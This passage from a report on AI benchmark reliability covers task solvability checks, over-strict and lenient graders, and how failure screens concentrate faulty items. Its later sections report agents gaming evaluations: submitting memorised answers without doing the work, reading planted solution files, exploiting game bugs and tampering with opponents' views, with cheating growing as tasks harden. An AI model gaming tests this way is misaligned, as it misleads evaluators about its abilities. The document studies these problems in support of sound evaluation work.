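Some tasks were wrongly marked feasible, which is also odd, because a search that completes a task proves the task can be done. Zhang and colleagues don't explain these errors. They may come from a checker in which GPT-4 writes a sequence of actions and the system verifies that the pages, fields and buttons exist, possibly without carrying out the actions.

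The fixed rules raised the share of tasks marked feasible, but people completed fewer tasks than on the original sites. Evidently, users can't always find a path even when one exists.

### Replaying the reference solution

Most environments have too many states to search exhaustively, but many come with a reference solution. Testers can run it from the starting state and check whether the grader passes it. A pass proves that a solution exists and that the grader accepts it, but not that anyone could find it from the instructions.

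The proof that a task can be solved is particularly weak in TASTE, the system that built Liam Cohen's airline task. Keren and colleagues run each reference sequence of calls to catch missing records and malformed calls. But the target database is defined as the one those calls produce, so any sequence that runs without errors will reach it. The reference calls for Liam's task would pass even if he never told the agent which flights he wanted.

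If a task's reference solution fails when replayed in a harder environment, that is weak evidence that the task is impossible there. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) imposed security restrictions like those many companies use on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Under their strictest policy, the agent can reach only approved internet domains, can write only to its workspace and a few other folders, and has no administrator rights. The original reference solutions still passed on 50 tasks. For 32 of the other 39, the researchers wrote new solutions that obeyed the policy, though five of these passed only after the researchers corrected an over-strict grader.

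The remaining seven tasks are impossible under the policy, and the proof comes from their instructions. Six require the agent to install or save something in a location that the policy makes read-only. The seventh requires a file from a website that the policy blocks, and no approved site has a copy. This kind of argument can be as conclusive as an exhaustive search if the restrictions work as described and nobody has overlooked a way around them.

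Including the seven tasks that no agent could have solved within the policy makes the agents look less able to cope with restrictions than they are. Over all 89 tasks, the strictest policy lowered Grok 4.5's success rate by 7.1 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 18.3. Over the 82 tasks with a witness, it lowered them by 2.4 and 13.5 points. The seven impossible tasks therefore account for about two-thirds of Grok's apparent loss and about a quarter of Claude's.

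The people who write a witness solution often know more than the tested agent does. Davidovich and colleagues' solution to a statistical programming task decrypts a protected program with the reference solution's password, and their solutions to two DNA-design tasks cut the sequences at positions taken from the reference. These runs prove that the policy leaves a way to reach the passing state, which was the study's question, but they don't prove that an agent could work out the answer. Other evidence shows that an agent could do so for the statistical task, since agents passed it in 61 per cent of their unrestricted runs.

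A passing run doesn't always show that a task can be solved as intended. The seventh impossible task asks for the number of tokens in a dataset. In one run under the strictest policy, the download failed and the agent counted nothing, but it submitted the correct number and passed. Davidovich and colleagues found 13 runs of this task that passed by submitting the expected number. The number may have been in the models' training data, but the runs aren't enough to establish its source. They also replaced one of their own early solutions, to a document-processing task, because it skipped reading the text from the scanned pages.

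### Solving the task independently

An independent solver, which can be a model or a person, gets the same instructions, tools and permissions as the tested agent, but no part of the answer. If it succeeds without cheating, it shows that a path exists and, unlike a replay, that someone can find it from the information provided. A single success may still be luck, such as a correct guess at Liam's flights, but repeated successes by different solvers would make that less likely.

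However, an independent solve can show that a task is possible only if some available solver can already do it. Davidovich and colleagues wrote a working solution for make-doom-for-mips, one of the 89 tasks, but agents failed it in all 36 unrestricted runs and all 36 runs under the strictest policy. A tester who required an independent solve by one of these agents would discard a solvable task that is beyond all of them, which is the kind of task needed to test the limits of current models.

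Keeping only the tasks that some agent has passed can discard many solvable ones. In the Terminal-Bench record that Lue Chee Lip and colleagues studied, no agent had honestly passed 125 of the 639 scored tasks. This rule would have removed all 125, including 78 that had a working reference solution and no defect that they could find. Every remaining task would be one that at least one of those agents had passed, so a later model could get full marks without showing that it can do anything that none of the earlier ones could.

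Human solvers can confirm that more tasks are solvable, but only those they have the expertise and patience to solve. Testers can also keep tasks not yet shown to be solvable in a separate set that doesn't count toward the main score. If a model or a person later solves one by permitted means, the tester can move it into the main set and reinterpret the earlier failures on it.

### Solving the task with hints

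With hints, a solver can show that a task is solvable even if it couldn't do the task alone, but the hints make this weaker proof. TASTE's helper agent, for example, is given the reference calls, shuffled and partly masked.

Keren and colleagues measured the accuracy of this check on human-written tasks from the original benchmark, using labels taken from a later, corrected edition. They counted a task as valid if the correctors had left it unchanged, and as invalid if the correctors had changed an action or substantially rewritten the instructions. They excluded tasks with minor corrections.

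| Domain | Tasks | Invalid tasks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Online shop | 86 | 9 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

Precision is the share of accepted tasks that are valid, and recall is the share of valid tasks that the check accepts. The check therefore rejected about a quarter of the valid airline tasks and a sixth of the valid shop tasks. If the rejected tasks were mostly the harder ones, a benchmark built this way will be easier than the pool it came from. For example, if the check accepted 95 per cent of 60 easy valid tasks and half of 40 hard ones, it would accept 77 tasks, and the share of hard tasks would drop from 40 to 26 per cent.

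The precision looks close to perfect, but it depends on how many of the candidates are invalid. Of the 86 shop tasks, 77 were valid. A recall of 0.83 means that the check accepted about 64 of them, and a precision of 0.97 means that it also accepted about 2 of the 9 invalid ones. That is an error rate of 22 per cent on invalid tasks, and it has little effect on precision only because invalid tasks were rare. If half the candidates were invalid, the precision would be

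(0.5 × 0.83) / (0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 2/9) ≈ 0.79,

and about one accepted task in five would be broken.

Nine invalid tasks are too few for a reliable estimate. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 3 to 60 per cent, and the airline result, with no errors in eight, is compatible with a rate as high as 37 per cent. Assuming that half the candidates are invalid isn't extreme for raw language model output, given what Zhang and colleagues found on their unrepaired websites. But TASTE's rule-based checks remove some broken tasks before the helper sees them, and Keren and colleagues don't report how many of the rest are invalid.

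TASTE also regenerates tasks that fail, so a task with a persistent fault has several chances to be accepted. If every version of a task is invalid and each has an independent 22 per cent chance of acceptance, the chance of accepting at least one of three versions is 1 − (7/9)³, or about 53 per cent.

The hints can also hide the fault the check is meant to find. They always include the tool names, so the helper on Liam's task would know to add bags even if Liam never clearly asked for them. If the flight numbers were among the arguments left in, the helper would know those too. The task could then pass the check even though an agent without hints would have to guess.

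The results on the finished benchmark are more reassuring. Of its 278 tasks, only 15 went unsolved (1 for the airline, 7 for the shop and 7 for the telecom company). If one in five tasks were impossible, about 55 should have gone unsolved. Unless the grader wrongly passed some runs, at most 15 tasks, or 5 per cent, can be impossible. Keren and colleagues' manual review judged all 15 valid and attributed the failures to the agents' mistakes, which suggests that the true number of impossible tasks is lower still.

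The benchmark's own developers did the manual review, so a second opinion from someone without the reference solutions would be useful. They didn't review tasks that at least one agent had passed, and some of those tasks may depend on a lucky guess. But together, the passes and the review are better evidence that the 278 tasks are solvable than the helper's precision on a different set of tasks.

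### Judging feasibility without a run

The weakest check is to have a language model read a task and judge whether it looks feasible. Nobody completes the task, so the judgement is only as reliable as the model's record on similar cases. When Zhang and colleagues used a single language model to guide repairs to their websites, 6.8 per cent of tasks were still wrongly marked feasible, about three times the rate for their full system. They also tested the checkers on 1,286 hand-labelled defects of all kinds. The single model found 67 per cent of them, and 22 per cent of its reports were false alarms. The full system did better but still missed about 8 per cent of the defects that made a task infeasible.

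Judgements that a task is impossible can be wrong. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents recognise that they lack the tools for a task and stop. Its developers took solvable tasks and removed the tools that seemed critical. People checked 283 of the resulting tasks and confirmed just over 94 per cent as infeasible, so up to 16 may still have had a solution. An agent that found one would be behaving well, but a test that requires it to stop would count this as a mistake.

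### The 125 unsolved Terminal-Bench tasks

Several checks together can at least sort unsolved tasks by the evidence for each. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues did this with the 28,801 runs in the development record of Terminal-Bench 3. Of these, 21,219 were ordinary attempts. Another 1,605 used the task author's reference solution, which tests whether a working path exists. A further 1,309 used an empty submission, which tests whether the grader rejects an agent that does nothing. In the remaining 4,668, an agent tried to pass by any available route, including cheating.

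They assigned each of the 125 unsolved tasks to the first class in the table whose condition it met.

| Class | Condition | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken reference | The reference solution fails | 14 | 11.2% |
| Infrastructure failure | Infrastructure caused at least half of the ordinary failures | 8 | 6.4% |
| Passable only by exploit | Independent evidence shows a way to bypass the grader | 4 | 3.2% |
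| Candidate for real hardness | At least one reference run exists, and every one passes | 78 | 62.4% |
| Solvability unknown | None of the above | 21 | 16.8% |

Among the unsolved tasks, 26 have a known defect that could explain why no agent passed them, and another 21 have no passing reference run on record. The 26 make up 21 per cent of the unsolved tasks but only 4 per cent of all 639. Such defects should be concentrated among failures, although this comparison leaves out any defects in the tasks that agents passed. Some of the 14 tasks with a broken reference may still be solvable, like the 32 for which Davidovich and colleagues wrote new solutions.

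The 78 candidates are good evidence that hard tasks exist, but the evidence for many individual candidates is slight. For 53 of the 78, the record has only one run of the reference solution. If an unstable task's reference solution passes 70 per cent of the time, a single run will usually miss the instability. Requiring at least two successful reference runs reduces the 78 to 25. A working reference solution also doesn't show that the grader would accept a different correct solution, or that agents failed at the difficult part of the task. In some runs, agents spent most of their effort installing software and doing other preparation.

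Some classifications also depend on disputed interpretations of what happened in a run. A panel of automated judges was unanimous on 48 of 53 contested runs, but its majority verdict matched the human label on only 41. The classifications depend less on the rule for infrastructure failures, since moving its threshold slightly from one half changed the class of only one to three tasks.

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose, but haven't run, an experiment that could reveal more about the candidates. A tester would keep the model, environment, grader and budget fixed and add information step by step over repeated runs. If a small hint reliably turned failure into success, the original task might have left something out. If agents needed extensive guidance, a missing ability would be more likely.

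The record also includes 555 submissions that never entered the benchmark. Agents passed an average of 64 per cent of runs on submissions that reviewers rejected as too easy, but only 17 per cent on those with ambiguous instructions and 18 per cent on those that were broken or behaved unpredictably. The reasons for rejection are approximate, because a language model assigned them in a single reading of the review discussions. Even so, rewarding a generator only for agents' failures would favour the ambiguous and broken submissions over those that worked but were too easy.

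## Correct answers marked wrong

A grader can accept the reference solution to a solvable task but reject other solutions that are just as good. For example, it might fail an agent that booked Liam Cohen a different connection through Chicago. Such false rejections undermine the fourth premise behind a capability claim, that the grader is right. Any large pool of tasks probably contains some graders like this. A generator that keeps the tasks models fail can end up with a higher proportion of them than the original pool, and a little algebra shows when this happens.

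### How a failure screen collects faulty graders

A *failure screen* is a rule that keeps only the items that chosen models get wrong. Suppose it runs on N items, and a share π of them have a fault that can turn a correct answer into a failure. (Here π and θ are shares, not the policy and the level they stood for earlier.) If a share c of the faulty items survives the screen, the survivors include πcN faulty items. If a share f of all items survives, there are fN survivors. The faulty share of the survivors is therefore

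θ = πcN / fN = πc / f.

The faulty share grows whenever faulty items survive more often than sound ones. If h is the share of sound items that survive, the same relation in terms of odds is

θ/(1 − θ) = [π/(1 − π)] · (c/h).

If a screen removes 90% of the faulty items and 90% of the sound ones, the proportion of faulty items stays the same. The screen's effect on that proportion depends only on the ratio c/h.

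Re-running failed tasks helps exclude those a model failed by chance, but it can raise the share of faulty tasks among those kept. If a model solves every task 80 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent of tasks have graders that reject half of all correct solutions, the model passes 40 per cent of its runs on the faulty tasks and 80 per cent on the others. A screen that requires one failure keeps 60 per cent of the faulty tasks and 20 per cent of the sound ones, so 14 per cent of the tasks kept are faulty. A screen that requires four failures in a row keeps 13 per cent of the faulty tasks and 0.16 per cent of the sound ones, so 81 per cent of the tasks kept are faulty.

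That pool contains no task that is too hard for the model. If another 10 per cent of the tasks were sound but too hard, they would survive any number of runs, and faulty tasks would make up 10 per cent of the survivors after one failure and 6 per cent after four. So the danger is greatest when a strong model screens a pool of mostly easy tasks.

### Photographs with the wrong label

To put measured numbers into the formula, people have to recheck every answer in a pool. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used ImageNet's validation set, which two groups had already rechecked. The set has 50,000 photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. In the ReImageNet relabelling, annotators drew a box around every noticeable object, while in ReaL, raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. According to ReImageNet, 11.1 per cent of the original labels are wrong, compared with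 15.7 per cent according to ReaL. For 86 per cent of images, the two agree on whether the original label is right. The figures below use ReImageNet unless otherwise stated.

Guo ran 103 public image classifiers on the set and built 482 screens from 66 of them, varying how many classifiers had to fail and how many crops of the image each one was given. The table shows three of these screens, and its last two columns are calculated from the formula.

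| Screen | Images surviving (f) | Wrong labels among survivors (θ) | Mislabelled images surviving (c) | Correctly labelled images surviving (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 27.6% | 58% | 19% |
| Four models fail | 10.8% | 41.4% | 40% | 7% |
| All 66 classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% | 21% | 1.7% |

The strictest screen removes four-fifths of the mislabelled images but more than 98 per cent of the correctly labelled ones, so most of the images that remain are mislabelled. Under ReaL, the mislabelled share is higher, at 69 per cent.

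Most of the other surviving images aren't what a benchmark builder would want either. A further 26 per cent have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier may have named a different object in the picture. Only 11 per cent are correctly labelled pictures of a single object that none of the 66 classifiers could name. Retesting the classifiers doesn't help to tell these groups apart. When they saw eight new crops of each surviving image, they gave the original label 0.7 per cent of the time.

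Guo also ranked the images by the classifiers' confidence in their labels, a common way to find labelling mistakes, and took as many of the lowest-ranked images as the strictest screen had selected. Of these, 58 per cent had wrong labels and 77 per cent were also in the strictest screen's selection. Someone building a hard benchmark would therefore keep most of the images that someone cleaning the dataset would correct or throw away.

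The overlap is not limited to ImageNet. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, made images harder or mislabelled them by controlled amounts, and found that a classifier's loss rises with both. The only measure they tried that rose with mislabelling but not with hardness was the distance, midway through training, between the classifier's internal representation of an image and the average representation for its assigned class. A tester who has only a finished model and a list of passes and failures cannot measure this distance, and needs another way to distinguish mislabelled items from hard ones.

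### How well the curve predicts other screens

Guo found that the error share depends mainly on how many images survive, however the screen gets there. Across 462 screens the share of mislabelled images that survive follows a power law, c = k·f^β. Put into the formula, this gives

θ = π · k · f^(β−1),

with k about 1.3 and β about 0.53. Each time the number of survivors halves, the share of wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4. The curve can't hold for ever. It would reach 100 per cent once fewer than about 1.6 per cent of images survived, so Guo caps it there.

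Guo then held the curve fixed and tested it on screens not used to fit it. For screens built from two other families of classifiers on the same images, its average error was 2.4 percentage points. Results were more mixed for rules copied from published benchmarks and for ImageNet-V2, a later set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's.

| Screen | Wrong labels, measured | Wrong labels, predicted |
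|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule: four models fail | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule: one model fails on all 324 zoomed crops | 53.6% | 47.3% |
| All 66 classifiers fail, on ImageNet-V2 | 66.7% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet-A's rule: one model fails when choosing among 200 classes | 24.1% | 60.4% |

The curve was also too low for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Fewer than 1 per cent of its labels are wrong, yet 7 of the 13 images that survived one strict screen for hard images were mislabelled. The best classifier in that experiment gets 99 per cent of the set right, so very few correctly labelled images were hard enough to survive. The strong model in a pool of easy tasks is in the same situation.

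The formula explains why ImageNet-A's rule errs in the opposite direction. When Guo let the classifier choose from all 1,000 classes, 6.9 per cent of the images survived, and 28 per cent of those had wrong labels, which is within 4 points of the prediction. Limiting the choice to 200 classes cut the survivors to 2.3 per cent, because the classifier could no longer confuse the object with any of the other 800. But the share of mislabelled images that survived also fell, from about 30 to about 9 per cent. Because c and f fell in nearly the same proportion, θ hardly changed, and the stricter screen was no better at selecting errors.

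Guo is the study's only author and had not released the code or data when the paper appeared. Several of the explanations come from analyses added after the main results.

### When the errors don't accumulate or don't matter

The copied rules leave out anything a benchmark's builders did after the screen, which may have mattered a great deal for ImageNet-A. People reviewed the images that passed its screen and kept clear pictures of a single object. Guo had a volunteer label 200 images from the released benchmark without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 140 of them and found 10 per cent of those mislabelled, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 16 per cent. That rate is no higher than the 11.1 per cent for ImageNet as a whole, and the interval also includes ImageNet's rate of 6.5 per cent for the same 200 classes. The estimate is rough, since the true share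 could be anywhere from 7 to 37 per cent depending on the 60 undecided images. Still, it is evidence that a benchmark can be screened for items that models fail on without filling up with labelling errors.

About half of the images in ImageNet-Hard come from ImageNet, and in 32 per cent of those that Guo could check, none of the answers the benchmark accepts is in the picture. The most accurate of the 103 models made half of its errors on such images. Yet when Guo replaced the accepted answers with the classes that people had found in each picture, that model's accuracy rose only from 64.3 to 65.3 per cent, a change whose confidence interval includes zero. No model in the top ten moved by more than two places.

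The change is small because wrong labels can raise a model's score as well as lower it. The correction turned 26 per cent of the model's errors into successes, but it also turned 13 per cent of its successes into errors. In those successes, the model had named something that wasn't there. On a benchmark like this, anyone who wants only the ranking or the overall level can almost ignore the label errors, but a reader who looks at individual failures to learn what the model can't do would be misled about half of them.

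It is less clear that the two effects would cancel in an agent's environment. For example, a coding test that requires a function name the task never specified fails some correct solutions without passing any incorrect ones, so fixing it could only raise scores.

### Graders for agents

All of this concerns images. The algebra applies to any pool, but nobody has rechecked every grader in a large pool of generated environments, so the evidence for such environments comes from audits of tasks that models had failed.

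The best known covers SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems taken from public software projects. A model reads the description of a bug and writes a fix, and hidden tests decide whether the fix works. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers independently reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

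- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded a particular implementation that the description didn't mention. One problem's tests import a function called get_annotation, so a working fix that names the function differently fails at once.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra behaviour. One problem describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that repaired three.
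- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other problems.

These are the false rejections that a failure screen should collect, and the share is close to Guo's 61 per cent. But the audit can't show that selecting for failure raised the share, because OpenAI gives no rate for the other 362 problems. If all of those are sound, 16 per cent of the benchmark is faulty, and selection raised the share by a factor of 3.6. If they are faulty at the same rate as the 138, selection didn't change the share.

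OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these tasks broken, while engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Overly strict tests were again among the main causes. A separate audit of the whole set, included in the LessWrong forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks are unsolvable.

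But models sometimes pass broken tasks. The best model on SWE-bench Pro had reached a pass rate of 80.3 per cent, so it failed about 144 tasks. Even if all of these were among the 200 broken tasks on the shorter list, the model must have passed at least 56 others on that list. Some broken tasks are easier to pass because their tests check too little, but by OpenAI's counts these make up only about 30 of the 200. On the other broken tasks it passed, the model presumably guessed the unstated requirement or remembered it from training. So c in the formula is well below 1 even for tasks that experts call broken, which limits how far a screen can concentrate them.

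In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) report a lower share for questions about images. They gave 12 models 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks. For 695 of them, no model's answer was marked correct. Reviewers checked these by hand and found defects in 27.8 per cent. Some questions had a wrong answer key, some were ambiguous, and for others the scoring program failed to recognise an equivalent answer, such as one rounded differently. The share is similar for unsolved Terminal-Bench tasks, about a fifth of which had a known defect.

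They later removed questions that models could answer without the picture and questions that nearly every model got right. They then reviewed suspicious items among the remaining 8,831 questions and confirmed 1,569 as defective, or 18 per cent of the remainder. The increase from 18 to 28 per cent is much smaller than Guo's, though the comparison is rough because the two groups of questions don't match exactly.

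The lowest figure comes from tests that an adversary wrote. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), a Red agent writes a hidden test for a bug embedded in a program, and a Blue agent has to repair the bug. Two of the paper's authors sampled 50 of the 158 cases in which Blue's program failed only Red's test. They judged that Blue had left the bug in place in 45 cases and repaired it legitimately in three, and were undecided on two. The false rejection rate is therefore 6 per cent (confidence interval 2 to 16 per cent). In two of the three legitimate repairs, Blue had correctly refused an invalid login token but reported a different error from the one the test required.

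Of these audits, this one is closest to an adversarially generated environment, and it is evidence against any general claim that such environments produce many false rejections. A fair test may be easier to write for one known bug than for a whole feature or a customer's trip. Across these audits, the share of failures that were faulty ranges from 6 to about 60 per cent, so a reader can't estimate the share for a new benchmark without checking that benchmark's own failures.

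Developers can't rely on noticing grader faults as they work. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 grader defects found while building a suite for agents that revive old software. Of these, 24 were false rejections and two were false acceptances. In all but one case, the developers had first blamed the model. The imbalance may partly arise because people investigate a surprising failure more readily than a pass.

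### What regret does with a faulty grader

A generator that maximises regret avoids only one kind of faulty grader, the kind that fails every agent, because it gets no reward when every agent fails. The table compares four environments, with regret estimated as a second agent's pass rate minus the target's. Except on the hard task in the first row, both agents can do the underlying work correctly nine times in ten.

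| Grader | Target passes | Second agent passes | Failure rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, on a hard task | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | **1.00** | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts only an unstated format, which the second agent always uses | 0 | 0.90 | **1.00** | **0.90** | 0 |
| Accepts only an unstated format, which the target uses half the time | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.45 | **0.25** |

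The grader that rejects everything has zero regret, so the generator drops it. The grader that accepts only the second agent's format has the highest regret in the table, even though the two agents are equally good at the task. If the second agent never made a mistake, that regret would be 1, the maximum for a pass-or-fail task. Learnability discards both of these graders but ranks highest the grader whose hidden format the target sometimes matches by chance. With these numbers, none of the three rules puts the sound task first.

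A better estimate of regret wouldn't help, because even exact regret compares the target with the best possible policy, and some policy always uses the accepted format. Nor would a solvability check, because the second agent's successful run shows that the task can be solved. During training, the reward may be harmless or even useful, because the target can learn the format. But a test of a fixed model counts a failure caused by the missing instruction as a lack of ability.

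Something close to this has happened by accident. One SWE-bench Verified problem, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't specify. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved it and, in its written reasoning, recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. This was one of 31 problems that GPT-5.2 solved although the reviewers had judged them almost impossible. If GPT-5.2 were the second agent and the target were equally skilled but had never seen the release notes, a regret-maximising generator would score this problem highly. Nobody has run that experiment, so we don't know how often a real generator would favour such problems.

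The share of the problem that regret removes depends on how often each kind of faulty grader occurs. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *VerifierBench* for graders that language models write. They gave each of 19 models the instructions and environment for 222 agent tasks, had it write a grading program for each task, and ran the programs on 4,993 hidden solutions with known verdicts. Of these solutions, 1,566 were correct, including the reference solutions and 1,344 variants that did the task in a different style or by a different route.

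All 19 models wrote graders that were too strict. On average, their graders passed between 21 and 70 per cent of the correct solutions for a task and rejected between 79 and 96 per cent of the wrong ones. The problem was worst on tasks that depend on the final state of an environment, such as a customer's records, where the average grader passed only 28 per cent of correct solutions.

In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, covering nine models, between 88 and 96 per cent of the false rejections came from graders that rejected every solution, right or wrong. A regret-based generator would discard these graders, and so would anyone who ran the reference solution through them, as Keren and colleagues did for their airline tasks. The remaining 4 to 12 per cent came from graders that pass some solutions and reject others. A regret-based generator can favour these graders, and the usual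 checks miss them.

### Finding the faults

Guo advises benchmark builders to run their screen on a set of relabelled images and report how many of the images it keeps have wrong labels. This takes little effort and gives a measured rate. But the rate applies only to those images, and the misses of 21 and 36 points in the table of predictions show how far off it could be on other data. No relabelled set exists for agents' environments, so the builder must have people check a random sample of the environments the screen keeps.

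People who check labels will miss errors too. Guo slipped images with known answers into the volunteer's pile, and the volunteer accepted 4 of the 14 wrong labels they gave a verdict on. Correcting for this raised one estimate, for the part of ImageNet-Hard that doesn't come from ImageNet, from 41 to 57 per cent. Two language models acting as judges found 68 per cent of the wrong labels on ImageNet images that had survived a screen, but only one of the volunteer's 14 on ImageNet-A. Testers who use model judges should therefore plant known faults of the kind they are looking for and count how many the judges find.

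Verified items can still be hard, but strict verification can also remove harder items that were labelled correctly. Guo took the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled object. The average accuracy of 36 other models rose from 22 to 44 per cent. Removing wrong labels explains only part of that rise. About 42 per cent of the images had wrong labels, and Guo's figures imply that the models scored roughly 30 per cent on the rest. The further rise to 44 must come from dropping correctly labelled pictures, many of them crowded scenes, that were harder than the ones that remained.

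Another approach looks for items on which good models do worse than weak ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, describe each item by a curve that gives the chance that a model of ability s matches the answer key:

P = g + (u − g) · σ(a(s − b)).

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates weak from strong models, g is the pass rate of the weakest models, and u is the pass rate of an arbitrarily strong model, which should be near 1 for a sound item. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, with u fixed first at 1 and then at 0. They flag the items that the second curve fits better, because stronger models are less likely to agree with the answer key on those items. According to the official answer to one flagged item, women in Japan are expected to take the lead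 in business meetings.

They applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95 per cent were mislabelled according to reference labels that GPT-5.4 had compiled from several strong models' judgements. Part of that precision may reflect agreement between language models. A simpler measure, disagreement between the answer key and the ten best models, reached 91.5 per cent.

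The method is weakest on the items that a strict failure screen keeps, because there is no curve to fit when every model fails an item. Land and Bikel leave such items out of the fit and examine them separately. A tester should therefore run the audit on the pool before screening it, which for agents means paying for many models to attempt tasks that the screen will then discard. A low ceiling can also mean that an item is sound but too hard for every current model.

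When every model fails a task, their answers can suggest that the grader is wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* treats it as a warning when several separately written programs agree with one another but disagree with the grader. For an airline task, a tester could compare the final databases from the failed runs. If five different agents all booked the same connection through Chicago and the reference solution booked another, the tester should check the timetable before concluding that the agents were wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that the grader is wrong, because models can share a mistake.

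The most direct remedy is to test the grader on correct solutions that differ from the reference in whatever the instructions leave open, such as the order of the steps, the wording, the tools or the place where a program is changed. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty graders, all written by GPT-6 Astra, to see why the model's own tests hadn't exposed the faults. For eight of them, Astra had tried only the kinds of solutions that its grader already accepted. For the other eight, it never got a correct solution to pass and handed in the grader anyway. One of these graders, for a banking task, rejected all nine correct solutions because they used a harmless look-up of a customer's past disputes that was missing from its list of permitted tools.

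Such a test covers only the alternatives that someone thought to write. Of the 1,344 variants in VerifierBench, 840 change the presentation and 504 take a different route or use a different implementation, but an agent may find a route that is not among them. The known verdicts also depend on the original benchmarks' graders, and Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their first 267 tasks because those graders or answer keys were faulty.

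Loosening a grader until it accepts every variant can also make it accept more wrong answers. In one of their two set-ups, when Yin and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write its graders with more reasoning effort, the new graders for function-calling tasks accepted 63 more correct solutions than the old ones. They also accepted 128 wrong solutions that the old ones had rejected, and rejected only three wrong solutions that the old ones had accepted.

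## Wrong answers marked right

The fourth premise also fails when a grader passes work that didn't succeed. Sometimes the agent makes an honest mistake that the grader doesn't check for, or exploits a flaw in the grader. A few undeserved passes barely change the score on easy tasks, but they can account for most of it on tasks hard enough to defeat the best current models.

### Undeserved passes when success is rare

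Suppose that a share u of an agent's runs, say 2 per cent, pass undeservedly, however hard the tasks are. If a share h succeed honestly, then undeserved passes make up u/(h + u) of all passes.

| Honest success (h) | Score (h + u) | Undeserved share of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 3% |
| 20% | 22% | 9% |
| 5% | 7% | 29% |
| 2% | 4% | 50% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |

The agent in the last row can't do any of the tasks, but a reader might take its 2 per cent score as the first sign of a new ability.

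A tester who knows u can subtract it from the score. But if u could be anywhere from 1 to 3 per cent and the score is 4 per cent, the honest success rate could also be anywhere from 1 to 3 per cent, a threefold range. The same uncertainty hardly matters for a score of 62 per cent.

Keeping only the tasks that the target model fails removes tasks with shortcuts it takes, but not those with shortcuts it missed. Suppose 10 of the 100 tasks kept have such a shortcut. A later model solves 2 of the 100 as intended and passes another 5 through shortcuts. It scores 7 per cent, but 5 of its 7 points of apparent progress over the target come from shortcuts.

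A lenient grader can also lead a generator that maximises regret to favour impossible tasks. If the second agent passes such a task by cheating in half of its runs and the target never cheats, the estimated regret is 0.5 instead of zero. The second agent's passing runs would also look like evidence that the task can be solved, unless someone checked how it passed. The honest target would then get a low score on tasks that nobody can solve.

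### Cheating on harder tasks

The rate of undeserved passes may change as tasks get harder. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, studied reward hacking, in which an agent meets a task's formal requirements while violating its purpose. They planted opportunities to cheat in text-based games so that a program could record every time an agent cheated.

Five models played three games: Wordle (guessing a five-letter word), the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. Each game had a bug in its rules and came with a file containing the solution. Roth and colleagues set five levels of difficulty, for example by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two, and ran each model ten times at each level of each game. For most models and games, the rate of cheating rose steadily with difficulty.

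With ten runs per combination, a rate near one half has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the overall trend is better evidence than the change between any two levels. The agents had permission to use the file system, and their instructions didn't specify which files were off limits, so some may have opened the solution out of curiosity. In a separate experiment, explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the rate for all five models but didn't eliminate cheating.

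The rate of cheating is not the same as the rate of undeserved passes. Reading the solution file reliably helped models win, but exploiting a bug often didn't. A model that cheated might have won anyway.

Cheating can come in clusters. When three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row with memory of the earlier games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. Error bars that treat each task as independent will therefore be too narrow if agents keep their memory between tasks.

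Models also differ in how often they cheat, which can distort a ranking. Across 12 models and 21 games, average cheating rates ranged from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one kind of cheating poorly predicted its rate for another. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's private instructions in 60 per cent of its three-game sequences, but tampered with what the opponent saw in only 6 per cent.

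### How to score a run in which the agent cheated

A tester who detects cheating still has to decide how to score it. Suppose a model plays 100 easy games and 100 hard ones, and can honestly win 90 per cent of the easy games and 10 per cent of the hard ones. It never cheats on the easy games, but it cheats successfully on 80 of the hard ones. Without cheating, it would have won half of the 200 games.

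| Treatment of the 80 cheating runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | (90 + 2 + 80)/200 | 86% |
| Leave them out | (90 + 2)/120 | 77% |
| Count them as failures | (90 + 2)/200 | 46% |

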